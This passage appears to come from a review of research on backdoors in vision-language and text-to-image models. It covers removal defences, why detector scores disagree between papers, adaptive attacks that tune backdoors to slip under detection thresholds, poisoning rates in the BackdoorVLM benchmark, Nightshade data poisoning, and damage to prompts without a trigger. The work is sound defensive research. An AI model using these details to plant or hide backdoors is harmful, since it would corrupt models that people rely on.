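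Fine-Pruning, one of the earlier defences, stopped the BadNets trigger from working on LLaVA captions but left most of the underlying backdoor in place. It cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the defended models on a few poisoned examples. After Fine-Pruning, as few as 50 examples brought the success rate back to a high level, whereas after OrthoPurify it rose much more slowly.

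The third aim can fail even when the other two succeed. VLOOD planted a backdoor in Qwen3-VL and also made its ordinary captions worse, and the defences dealt with the two problems very differently. The table uses CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones. Models backdoored by the other five attacks scored between 66 and 79.

| Defence against VLOOD on Qwen3-VL | Attack success rate (%) | CIDEr on clean images |
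|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples | 91.0 | 70.4 |
| Fine-Pruning | 22.7 | 63.1 |
| OrthoPurify | 0 | 25.0 |

Clean fine-tuning repaired the captions but barely affected the backdoor, while OrthoPurify removed the backdoor but did not improve the captions. Yang and colleagues attribute the caption damage to extra terms in VLOOD's training, whose effects lie outside the hijacked directions. They add that nobody would deploy such a visibly broken model. That is true here, but milder damage might go unnoticed, and a projection that removes only hijacked directions would not repair that either. The projection did help in other cases, raising TrojVLM's score on LLaVA from 107.7 to 130.1.

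### What OrthoPurify needs

The method takes 46 seconds on one consumer graphics card and does not slow the model afterwards. PurMM more than triples the time per query, and in the same tests the TrojVLM attack still worked half the time against it.

OrthoPurify needs the original weights and a few clean examples. Eight were enough to stop the attacks in one test. The method also uses the examples to identify legitimate changes, so their quality affects how much it removes. When Yang and colleagues used captions from a different photo collection, the BadNets trigger still stopped working, but the caption score fell from 121.5 to 111.8. Matching examples had raised it to 125.9. Several backdoors survived when the method compared three directions instead of ten.

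An angle above 50° does not prove that a model has a backdoor. When Yang and colleagues applied OrthoPurify to clean fine-tuned models, it found directions to remove in every case. Across two models and two tasks, removing them raised three of the four scores slightly and lowered LLaVA's question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9. A cautious user could therefore run the method on any downloaded model, at the risk of a small drop in performance, but couldn't use it to tell whether someone had tampered with the model.

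The 50° threshold is also less safe than the wide gap between 30° and 70° suggests. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the defence and trains the backdoor to keep its angles small. At the default threshold, the trigger still worked 91% to 96% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced this to zero, with caption scores close to those of the undefended model. When they trained the backdoor to keep its angles even smaller, it stopped working even without the defence. They tested this with one attack on one model. A defender can't tell whether the lower threshold is necessary, but can lower it gradually as long as performance on clean examples holds up.

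No threshold lets OrthoPurify remove a backdoor that is already in the original weights. The method uses only the difference between the two versions, so such a backdoor cancels out in the subtraction.

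## How detectors are tested and why their scores disagree

Most tests of input-level detectors follow the same plan. Researchers plant backdoors in an open image model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, using four or five published attacks. They run equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts through each backdoored model and report AUROC, accuracy or F1. For example, SET was tested on 500 prompts of each kind per attack, and NDDL on 1,000.

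With such similar tests, one might expect a detector to score about the same whoever runs it, but the scores often differ widely.

### The same detector in two papers

SET disturbs the attention layers, and NDDL predicts each denoising step from the one before. They come from different teams, each with a first author named Li. Both teams compared their method with T2IShield and NaviT2I, and the table gives the AUROC of these two older methods as percentages. The SET team ran both of T2IShield's detectors, and the distance detector's score comes first.

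| Detector | Attack | SET tests | NDDL tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 36.3 and 45.0 | 85.8 |
| T2IShield | Rickrolling | 99.9 and 99.9 | 86.1 |
| T2IShield | BadT2I | 72.3 and 99.8 | 84.6 |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | 70.8 | 95.5 |
| NaviT2I | Rickrolling | 99.9 | 89.1 |
| NaviT2I | BadT2I | 99.9 | 96.9 |

T2IShield does worse than guessing on EvilEdit in the SET tests but fairly well in the NDDL tests. It looks for triggers that overwhelm the rest of the prompt. Rickrolling's triggers can do this and EvilEdit's does not, so T2IShield should score lower on EvilEdit than on Rickrolling. Its score is at least 55 points lower in the SET tests, but hardly any lower in the NDDL tests. Other results are closer to the SET team's. Wang and colleagues, who built T2IShield, measured an AUROC of 57.1% for its distance detector on EvilEdit, and Xu and colleagues measured an F1 of 36.0%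 for T2IShield.

The random choice of prompts can't explain gaps this large. With 500 prompts of each kind, it typically changes an AUROC by less than two points.

Both teams used the trigger "beautiful cat", so the trigger doesn't explain the difference in scores either. EvilEdit also calculates its change to the weights directly, so random variation in training can't have made one team's backdoor stronger. The teams could still have used different targets, since neither names the one it used.

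The SET team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for these tests and the NDDL team used 1.5, but this difference probably matters little. Zhai's team tested NaviT2I on both versions and found almost the same average accuracy. They also measured an AUROC of 85.5% on EvilEdit with version 1.4, about 15 points above the SET team's result on the same version.

Retraining could explain part of T2IShield's gap. Its covariance detector needs labelled triggered prompts, so a score of 85.8% would be unsurprising if it was trained on EvilEdit prompts for the NDDL paper. The paper doesn't specify which of T2IShield's two detectors it tested or with what setup. NaviT2I has no classifier to train, so retraining can't explain its gap.

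Thresholds shouldn't matter, because AUROC doesn't use one. There is an exception. Suppose someone computes AUROC from a detector's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores. If the detector flags a share $d$ of triggered prompts and a share $f$ of benign ones, and ties count half, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=d(1-f)+\tfrac12\big[df+(1-d)(1-f)\big]=\tfrac12(1+d-f).$$

If AUROC is computed from a detector's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores, it equals the accuracy when there are equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts. The NDDL team may have computed it this way, because AUROC and accuracy never differ by more than 1.1 points in their main results, whereas they differ by as much as 44 in the SET team's results. The NDDL team's AUROC would then depend on the threshold. This wouldn't explain why their results are higher, because reducing scores to decisions normally lowers the AUROC.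 Accuracy differs between teams even more than AUROC does. NaviT2I's accuracy on EvilEdit was 61.2% in the SET team's tests, 71.7% in those of Zhai's team and 94.8% in the NDDL team's.

The most likely cause of the disagreement is the choice of prompts. For EvilEdit, the SET team used captions about cats for the triggered prompts but not the benign ones. Zhai's team used them for both groups and got a score between the other two. The NDDL team took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into an image generator. These are often long, and Dynamic Attention Analysis detected triggers more easily in longer prompts. However, the NDDL team doesn't say whether its benign prompts also mentioned cats, or how it fitted "beautiful cat" into prompts on other subjects.

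Neither paper tests the other's method, so SET's average of 95.1% and NDDL's accuracy of 98.5% on EvilEdit don't show which method is better. NDDL's code and data are public, so someone could run its detectors on the kind of prompts the SET paper uses. Until someone does, it's unsafe to compare scores from different papers.

### A score of 5.5%

The lowest AUROC in the SET tests is 5.5%, for T2IShield's covariance detector on IBA. Given a benign prompt and a triggered one, the detector rated the benign prompt as more suspicious in 94.5% of pairs. A score this far below 50%, like BadActs's 2.0% on BadT2I, means that the detector found a large difference between the two kinds of prompt but ranked them in the wrong order.

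Reversing the ranking would turn the 5.5% into 94.5%, but it would also turn the detector's 99.9% on Rickrolling into 0.1%. A defender doesn't know in advance which attack a model contains, so they can't tell which direction to use. Flagging prompts with unusually high or low scores would avoid this choice, but it would roughly double the false alarms from benign prompts if their scores spread evenly on both sides.

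Such a score can also mean that the detector responds to the prompts themselves rather than to the backdoor. IBA's triggered prompts share a sentence structure, and a prompt's word order and length may affect attention maps even in a clean model. The SET team explains how it chose prompts for the other four attacks but not for IBA. T2IShield's distance detector scored 94.1% on IBA when tested by Wang and colleagues, who made each benign prompt by removing the trigger from a triggered one. It scored 40.9% on IBA in the SET team's test.

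As a control, a tester can run both sets of prompts through a clean copy of the model, where the trigger does nothing. If the AUROC is still far from 50%, the detector is picking up a difference between the prompts that is unrelated to the backdoor. The SET and NDDL papers do not report this control.

### When triggers are rare

Half the prompts in a standard test contain a trigger. In real use, the share is probably tiny. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 has a trigger, and that a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. A million prompts then contain 100 triggered ones, of which it catches 95, and 999,900 benign ones, of which it flags 49,995. Its precision is

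$$\frac{95}{95+49{,}995}\approx 0.2\%.$$

About 526 of every 527 alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one benign prompt in 10,500.

The usual tests are too small to show that a detector is this accurate. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

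AUROC doesn't help much here either, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and only the strictest ones are usable. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 95%. The first scores 90% of triggered prompts higher than any benign prompt and can't distinguish the other 10% from benign prompts. The second detector's scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for triggered prompts and one for benign prompts. With the threshold set to flag one benign prompt in 10,000, the first detector catches 90% of triggered prompts and the second catches only about 8%.

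A service could run a second detector on the flagged prompts. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would leave 90 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones, a precision of 3.5%. Two detectors that both react to unusual prompts would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Whether that is good enough depends on how the service responds to an alarm, because a false alarm does little harm if the prompt is sent to a different model and much more if the user is blocked.

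### What access to the model's internals adds

Some detectors use only the generated images, so a customer of a closed image service can run them. Comparing them with detectors that use attention maps and activations gives an idea of how much access to the model's internals helps a defender.

*UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, relies on the idea that a trigger keeps producing the same picture when the rest of the prompt changes. The method adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the end of a prompt, generates a picture for each version and uses an image encoder to measure how similar the pictures are. It flags the prompt if the average similarity between pairs is above a threshold set on benign prompts. Four pictures, which make six pairs, are enough for good results.

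Guan and colleagues tested UFID on Stable Diffusion and reported an average AUROC of 89%, with the best results on VillanDiffusion. They list T2IShield's results beside UFID's, but copied them from the original T2IShield paper because the code wasn't available. The two methods were therefore not tested on the same prompts.

The SET team later compared UFID with detectors that use the model's internals. On VillanDiffusion, where the whole triggered picture is fixed, UFID scored 99.9% and SET 99.6%, so access to the internals gave no advantage there. On EvilEdit, UFID scored 49.0% against SET's 83.4%, and on IBA 13.7% against 92.9%. Guan and colleagues had warned that UFID would do poorly when triggered pictures are as varied as normal ones.

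UFID's scores also disagree between papers. On Rickrolling, its own developers measured about 90%, the SET team 37.4% and the NDDL team 61.7%. On BadT2I, the SET team measured 28.7% and the NDDL team 71.4%. For both attacks, the SET and NDDL scores add up to about 100%, as they would if one team had ranked the prompts in reverse. This may be a coincidence, because the scores for EvilEdit don't fit the pattern.

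UFID is weak partly because it compares whole pictures, which a defender can avoid even without internal access. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the picture with the prompt, object by object. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog under an umbrella and the picture shows a cat under an umbrella beside a tree. BlackMirror uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt and a vision-language model to list those in the picture. It makes the second list several times and keeps only objects that appear in at least half the runs. It treats the umbrella as safe because it is in both lists, and the missing dog and the unrequested cat and tree as suspicious.

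Ordinary image models often add objects the prompt didn't mention, such as a tree, so BlackMirror checks whether each change persists. It removes safe objects such as the umbrella from the prompt, generates new pictures and asks the vision-language model whether each one contains the suspicious object. BlackMirror converts the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability and averages it over the pictures. If the cat averages 0.9 and the tree 0.3, only the cat suggests a backdoor. An object's absence also counts as a persistent change if the object stays missing from the new pictures.

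Li and colleagues report that BlackMirror does better in some tests than methods with access to a model's internals. In their comparison, T2IShield's precision on EvilEdit was only 42.9%, further evidence that T2IShield is weak on that attack. BlackMirror checks separately for changed objects, added patches and changed styles, so it could miss a backdoor with another kind of target.

The clearest advantage of internal access is speed. NaviT2I can reject a prompt after the first denoising step, whereas UFID and BlackMirror need several finished images. The difference in accuracy depends more on the attack.

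### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive test uses a backdoor designed by someone who knows how the detector works. In most reported adaptive tests, making a backdoor harder to detect also made it less reliable. When Guan and colleagues tested UFID this way, detection gradually worsened as they made the triggered pictures more varied, but the backdoor soon stopped producing its target. They used a small image generator that takes no text, so the result may not apply to models that take text prompts.

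The trade-off doesn't always protect the defender. OrthoPurify, at its default setting, failed against a backdoor that still worked more than 90% of the time. Developers usually design the adaptive attacks on their own defences, and an outsider might find a better one. The SET paper lists adaptive settings among its tests but gives no results for them, and the NDDL paper reports no adaptive test.

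### A benchmark for vision-language models

If every team used the same backdoored models and prompts, many of these disagreements would disappear. For generative vision-language models, the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark provides part of this. It applies 12 attacks to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using text triggers, image triggers and combinations of the two. The attacks have five kinds of target:

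- refusing to answer
- adding the attacker's text to a normal answer
- complying with harmful requests
- replacing one concept with another
- describing every image as if it were one particular picture

With about 1% of the training data poisoned, text triggers worked at least 97% of the time for every target except replacing a concept, where they worked 18% to 78% of the time. Image triggers were less reliable. A faint image blended over the whole picture made LLaVA refuse 97.3% of the time and Qwen 64.3%, while a small patch almost never worked. When a trigger combined a patch with words, the models mostly learned the words. With one such trigger, LLaVA always refused when given the words alone and never when given the patch alone.

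A detector may have nothing to find when it is tested on a trigger that doesn't work. Patch triggers worked reliably for most targets when 5% of the data was poisoned, and the tests of BYE, TCAP and PurMM mainly used 10%. Those tests provide little evidence about text triggers planted with far fewer examples, which can be just as effective, according to the benchmark.

The benchmark also measures how well the models handle ordinary inputs, but the results are hard to interpret because it compares each backdoored model with the original model before any fine-tuning. LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 76.7 to about 75.2, and it fell by the same amount when the trigger never worked, so ordinary fine-tuning is a more likely cause than the backdoor. A model fine-tuned on the same clean data without the poisoned examples would be a better comparison.

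Evidence of damage is clearer in the attacks that replace a concept. With the patch as the trigger, LLaVA produced the attacker's concept in 17.1% of triggered cases and in 11.2% of cases with no trigger. For Qwen, the figures were 19.9% and 7.9%. The original models never produced it without a trigger. The backdoor barely worked because the attacked models had partly learned the false concept without learning to reserve it for images with the patch.

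The benchmark's developers say it does not yet properly support tests of detection or removal. Researchers can use it to plant comparable backdoors, but they still have to choose their own inputs and thresholds to test a detector.

### Scanners that read only the prompt

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of defence on unified autoregressive models, which produce text and images as one sequence of tokens, without denoising. They ran four existing scanners that check only the prompt, not the model's internals. Two are classifiers for prompt injection, meaning text intended to override a model's instructions. The other two check for invisible characters and gibberish, respectively.

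For each trigger, the scanners processed 100 clean and 100 triggered prompts. Some triggers were common words such as "freedom", and one was a Greek letter that looks like the Latin "o". The injection classifiers flagged almost nothing, and the scanner for invisible characters flagged nothing, since the Greek letter is visible. The gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts with the Greek letter, but only 4% to 6% of those with common words. It flagged no clean prompts in this small sample.

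None of these scanners was made to find backdoors, so the result mainly shows that a general-purpose prompt filter cannot replace a backdoor detector. A prompt containing "freedom" looks harmless because it is harmless in any other model. Braun and colleagues leave open whether existing backdoor screening methods would work on unified autoregressive models. SET, NDDL and Dynamic Attention Analysis would need substantial changes because they all take measurements over denoising steps.

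### Models and harms outside the tests

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 date from 2022, and most of the vision-language models in these tests have seven or eight billion parameters. The strongest models in use are much larger, and many are closed. Few detection tests include diffusion transformers, the design behind many newer image generators. The NDDL tests include two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, but they use far fewer attacks on these than on the older models and leave T2IShield out of the comparison.

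Details that seem minor can change a detector's score. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the NDDL team measured an AUROC of 82.5% for NaviT2I on Rickrolling. Zhai's team had measured 99.9% on the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt and 82.8% on the version that changes the style. The NDDL team doesn't say which version it used, but the results would agree if it used the style version.

A larger gap in the tests is that nearly every score measures how well a detector separates benign prompts from triggered ones, without checking whether the model handles the benign prompts correctly. Chen and Zhu's altered model drew a cat in colour when they asked for a black-and-white photo. A standard test would count that prompt as benign and mark the detector as correct for raising no alarm.

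## Semantic corruption on prompts without a trigger

Trigger-free semantic corruption occurs when planting a backdoor in a model makes its output match the meaning of a trigger-free prompt less well than a clean model's output would. The black-and-white cat that came out in colour is an example. The cause is the hardest part to check, because it depends on how the model would have behaved after the same training without a backdoor.

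Several other faults look the same to a user. Some backdoors are triggered by a prompt's meaning. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that responds to any description of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Such a prompt looks harmless, but it contains the trigger, so the backdoor is working as intended. Other attacks have no trigger. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that deliberately corrupts an ordinary word by poisoning a model's training data, so that the model draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

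Fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes how a model handles prompts. Training a model on X-rays shifts the embeddings of many prompts, but this semantic drift does harm only if the pictures get worse. A model can also lose quality on every subject. When Chen and colleagues compared seven attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, IBA lowered the average CLIP similarity between benign prompts and their pictures from 0.264 to 0.159 and raised the FID from 24.5 to 48.7. A routine benchmark reveals damage on that scale. Chen and Zhu focus on damage that a benchmark can miss because most of it affects the target neighbourhood, the benign prompts whose meaning is close to the target.

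### Why the space around the target bends

Rickrolling trains the text encoder to give triggered prompts the target's embedding and to preserve the embeddings of clean prompts, so that users notice nothing. When Struppek and colleagues left out the second goal, the average cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings of ordinary captions was 0.27 instead of 0.98, and the encoder's accuracy at labelling pictures was 2.2% instead of 69.2%.

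The clean captions used to limit changes to the encoder come from a general collection, and probably few of them describe a grayscale photo. They therefore do little to protect the region around a black-and-white target, which is also where the attack maps the triggered prompts. Chen and Zhu argue that the target itself hardly moves, while the embeddings around it shift to accommodate the triggered prompts.

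They describe this with a drift vector, the difference between a prompt's embeddings in the backdoored and clean encoders:

$$\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x).$$

Let $x_0$ be the target and $x$ a prompt whose meaning differs from it slightly. A first-order expansion gives

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\,(x-x_0).$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix of slopes, which give the rate at which the drift changes as a prompt moves away from the target in each direction. In one dimension, suppose the target drifts by 0.01, the slope is 0.5 and a neighbouring prompt is 0.2 away. The neighbour drifts by $0.01+0.5\times0.2=0.11$, eleven times as far as the target.

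Text has no in-between values, so nobody can move a prompt by a tiny amount and read off the slope. Chen and Zhu compare whole prompts instead. They take a starting prompt, such as one for a grayscale photo of a cat, and make neighbours by replacing the description with another from the same set, such as "monochrome photo". They often add a phrase like "cinematic lighting" as well. For $M$ neighbours $x_i$, the local sensitivity ratio is

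$$g(x_0)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert_2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two prompts are 0.2 apart in the clean encoder and their drift vectors differ by 0.1, the ratio is 0.5.

The ratio was generally higher around black-and-white prompts than around control prompts. Part of that gap could come from the ratio's denominator, the distance between two prompts in the clean encoder. "Black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo" mean the same thing, whereas the controls replace "photo" with phrases such as "close-up photo", which change the meaning more. If the black-and-white pair is closer together in the clean encoder, the same amount of change produces a higher ratio.

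Chen and Zhu also ask whether the neighbours' drift varies in many directions or only a few. They stack the differences $\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)$ as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values $s_j$ measure the variation along each of its main directions, and the share in the top $k$ is

$$\mathrm{EVR@}k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

The top two directions hold $10/11$, or 91%, of the variation when the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, and 67% when all three values are equal. The share for $k=2$ was higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls. Each set has only six descriptions, so the neighbours can't differ from the starting prompt in many ways. The share would therefore be fairly high even after a harmless change, so only the difference between the groups counts as evidence.

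In many layers of the encoder, a few leading directions accounted for most of the drift of black-and-white prompts, while the drift of dog prompts was spread over more directions. Chen and Zhu suggest that the encoder represents styles as directions shared by many prompts, so changing those directions affects all of them. Shan and colleagues also found styles easier to corrupt than objects, but their explanation is that a style affects the whole picture and an object only part of it.

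This account explains why embeddings near the target should move, but not why the pictures should become less black and white. The movement could just as well have strengthened the style. Backdoor training does seem to strengthen the target in vision-language models, since Guo and colleagues found that training a model to output "dog" when a trigger is present also makes it more likely to output "dog" without one.

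### Measuring drift and misalignment

Chen and Zhu combine two measurements in a framework they call SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift). Both need a clean reference model. The semantic drift score compares the directions of a prompt's two embeddings:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose the clean embedding is (1, 0) and the backdoored one is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so the cosine is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. The drift vector is (−0.2, 0.6). If the backdoored embedding were (2, 0), it would be twice as long as the clean one, but the score would be 0 because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

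The other measurement checks whether the pictures suffer. Both models draw the prompt from the same random seed, giving $I_{\text{clean}}$ and $I_{\text{bd}}$. A clean copy of CLIP then computes the similarity $s$ between the prompt and each picture:

$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,I_{\text{bd}})-s(x,I_{\text{clean}}).$$

A negative value means the backdoored model's picture fits the prompt less well. Chen and Zhu compare groups of prompts instead of setting a threshold for a single prompt, because CLIP similarities aren't comparable from one prompt to another.

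CLIP can also miss damage. When Shan and colleagues poisoned the concept "dog", a CLIP classifier still accepted some pictures of six-legged animals as dogs. When they used 25 poisoned examples for a concept, people rated only 40% of the accepted pictures as usable.

### Black-and-white photos, blurry photos and dogs

The main experiments used the version of Rickrolling that adds an attribute to the prompt. Chen and Zhu planted the backdoors in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the denoiser and autoencoder unchanged, so any change in the pictures had to come from the encoder. The targets were a black-and-white style, a blurry style and a dog.

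For each style, 120 target-related prompts paired 20 subjects, such as a woman, a bridge and a cake, with six descriptions of the style. The 120 control prompts paired the same subjects with neutral descriptions such as "studio photo", so a difference between the groups can't come from the subjects. The prompts for the dog target used 20 words for dogs and dog breeds.

The average drift score of the target-related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls for black and white, 3.17 times for blurry and 1.50 times for the dog. These ratios don't measure how far the prompts drifted, and a ratio can be large simply because the controls hardly drifted. In each case, a few target-related prompts drifted much further than the rest.

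The pictures give a more mixed result. For the black-and-white target, the loss of similarity reached 0.10, about a third of a typical similarity of 0.30. This is the far end of the distribution and not the average. To compare the groups as wholes, Chen and Zhu used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\overline{\Delta s}_{\text{related}}-\overline{\Delta s}_{\text{control}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{related}}^2/n_{\text{related}}+\sigma_{\text{control}}^2/n_{\text{control}}}} .$$

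The test gave $t=-3.61$, and the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance was below 0.001. With one value for each of 120 prompts per group, multiplying the size of $t$ by $\sqrt{2/120}$ gives a gap of about 0.47 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed, a random black-and-white prompt would have lost more similarity than a random control about 63% of the time. The test therefore detects damage across the group, but most individual prompts would not reveal it.

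The probability is also somewhat too low because the test treats the 120 prompts as independent, even though some are nearly the same, such as a "grayscale photo" and a "grayscale image" of the same cat.

For the dog target, $t$ was 0.21, so the test found no difference between the groups. Chen and Zhu nevertheless argue that the attack causes severe failures on a few dog prompts, and they support this with the worst values in each group:

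| Point in the distribution | Change for dog-related prompts | Change for control prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | −0.0185 | −0.0126 |
| Worst 5% | −0.0261 | −0.0229 |
| Worst 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0423 |

The gap between the columns narrows towards the bottom, whereas it should widen if the damage were concentrated in a few prompts. At the worst 1%, the controls do slightly worse, but each group has only about 120 prompts, so that row depends on one or two of them. The dog experiment therefore shows some drift in the embeddings but no convincing evidence of damage to the pictures.

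### Was it the backdoor?

A further test shows that the damage depends on which weights the attack changes. Textual Inversion creates a backdoor by optimising only the embedding of one placeholder token, leaving the rest of the text encoder frozen. When this attack used a black-and-white target, the similarity changes for related and control prompts clustered around zero and overlapped almost completely.

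This result is expected, because a prompt without the placeholder passes through exactly the same encoder as before, so its embedding can't change. There were still a few negative outliers. If those prompts really lacked the placeholder, the outliers must come from something other than the backdoor, such as small numerical differences between runs, and would indicate how noisy the measurement is.

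The test doesn't show whether the backdoor caused the damage in Rickrolling, because any training of the shared weights might do the same. For comparison, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions, and its similarities stayed close to those of the original. But they scored that encoder only on general prompts, so it is unknown how it would have handled the 120 black-and-white prompts, which are the relevant ones for this question.

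For a different test, Struppek and colleagues set the weight of the backdoor objective to zero, so the encoder went through the usual training but learned no backdoor. Such an encoder would be a nearly ideal control here, because scoring it on the black-and-white prompts would separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the training.

The study also covers few attacks. Chen and Zhu didn't test IBA or any attack that changes only the denoiser, such as EvilEdit. Denoiser-only attacks have a semantic drift score of zero by definition, but the similarity measure could still detect damage from them. Because Chen and Zhu backdoored the models themselves and knew the targets, they report how much damage they found, not how often SEMAD would identify a backdoored model.

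### What an average hides

Earlier tests of Rickrolling found almost no harm to benign prompts. Chen and Zhu explain this by the way benchmarks average over many subjects. Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a benchmark ask for black-and-white pictures and each loses 0.10 of similarity, while the rest are unaffected. The average falls by

$$0.01\times0.10=0.001,$$

for instance from 0.300 to 0.299. Enough prompts would make a change of 0.001 statistically detectable, but nobody would take it for a serious fault.

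Most subjects appear in far fewer than one per cent of captions. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of a large image collection and found that more than 92% of nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. At that rate, a drop of 0.10 in the score for a damaged subject lowers the average by at most 0.00004. A benchmark of 5,000 captions would include about two on that subject.

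The published averages for Rickrolling fit this explanation, though they would also fit a backdoor that did no damage. Struppek and colleagues measured these values for the version that substitutes a whole prompt:

| Encoder | FID | Accuracy at labelling pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.05 | 69.82 |
| Backdoored | 17.54 | 69.24 |
| Same training with no weight on the backdoor | 17.68 | 69.11 |

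The backdoored encoder and the encoder trained without a backdoor are both slightly worse than the clean one. This suggests that the small decline comes from the training itself and that the averages contain no trace of the backdoor. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Rickrolling slightly raised the average similarity, from 0.264 to 0.269.

Those tests also included LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look and is 0 when they are identical. VillanDiffusion's benign pictures had practically the same FID and average similarity as the clean model's, but their LPIPS was 0.67, the highest of the seven attacks. So individual pictures had changed a great deal even though the averages had barely changed. These changes aren't necessarily damage, because a different cat in a different pose also gives a high LPIPS.

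### Damage that spreads from a poisoned word

Nightshade provides independent evidence that poisoning one concept also damages related ones. Shan's team built it for artists and other copyright owners, who can alter pictures before posting them so that a company scraping them without permission trains a worse model. The pictures look normal to people, but the model learns from them as though they showed something else. Around 100 such pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL. After Shan's team poisoned "hat" towards "banana" in Stable Diffusion 2, the cross-attention map for "hat" followed the shape of a banana.

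They then prompted the poisoned models for other concepts and counted how often a CLIP classifier failed to recognise the requested concept in the generated image. Distance here is between text embeddings.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 poisoned pictures (%) | Failures with 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85 | 97 |
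| Up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 96 |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 88 |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 55 |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 6 |

Clean models fail up to 8% of the time, so the 1,929 distant concepts were probably unharmed. This is the local pattern that Chen and Zhu describe, on a much larger scale. It also illustrates the problem with averages. Across all 2,000 concepts, the average failure rate with 100 poisoned pictures is

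$$\frac{1\times85+5\times76+13\times69+52\times22+1929\times5}{2000}\approx6.1\%,$$

which is within the normal range for a clean model, although the model gets "dog" wrong 85% of the time.

The damage from poisoning individual concepts can accumulate. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one model, its average image-text similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.24, and even untargeted prompts produced poor images. With 500 poisoned concepts, the similarity fell to 0.21, about the same as for random noise.

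Embedding distance doesn't predict all of the damage. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons and paintings in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, although the text encoder places these prompts far from "fantasy art". After the team poisoned an art style with 200 pictures, prompts naming only an artist known for that style failed 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Checking only the nearest prompts in embedding space would miss such cases. The link between an artist and a style may be in the denoiser, which learned it from pictures.

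Chen and Zhu tested a simplified version of the Nightshade attack using 100 mislabelled pet photographs. The word "dog" served as the trigger and "cat" was the target. Dog prompts drifted most, cat prompts less and control prompts least. The images generated for cat prompts also lost similarity.

The paper doesn't specify which weights were trained. Its semantic drift score depends only on the text encoder, and the score is not zero, so the encoder must have changed. If the denoiser also changed, the loss of similarity could come from either part. Cats and dogs are also close in meaning, so the cat prompts might have drifted because they are near the target or because they are near the poisoned word.

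Backdoors with a semantic trigger can also corrupt outputs for prompts that resemble the trigger. Chen and colleagues gave their model prompts that lacked one element of the trigger scene, such as the garden. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, between 3% and 18% of these prompts still produced the target, and on Stable Diffusion XL, 38% of the prompts without the cat did. Unrelated prompts never produced the target. These failures also count as trigger-free corruption because the prompts don't contain the whole trigger, but the affected prompts are close to the trigger instead of the target.

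### Side effects of erasing concepts

If distorting the representation space around a concept is enough to harm neighbouring concepts, well-intentioned edits to a model should harm them too. One such edit is concept erasure, which developers use to stop image generators from producing unwanted content such as nudity or a living artist's style. It is meant to change how the model represents one concept and leave the others intact.

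In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 5,056 prompts for 79 everyday objects of various sizes, colours and materials, and generated four pictures per prompt. The original model correctly drew the concepts that erasure should leave intact about 92% of the time. After erasure, that fell to between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and on the automatic classifier used to check the pictures. Concepts close to the erased one did worst. For example, erasing "red car" also made the model worse at drawing red buses.

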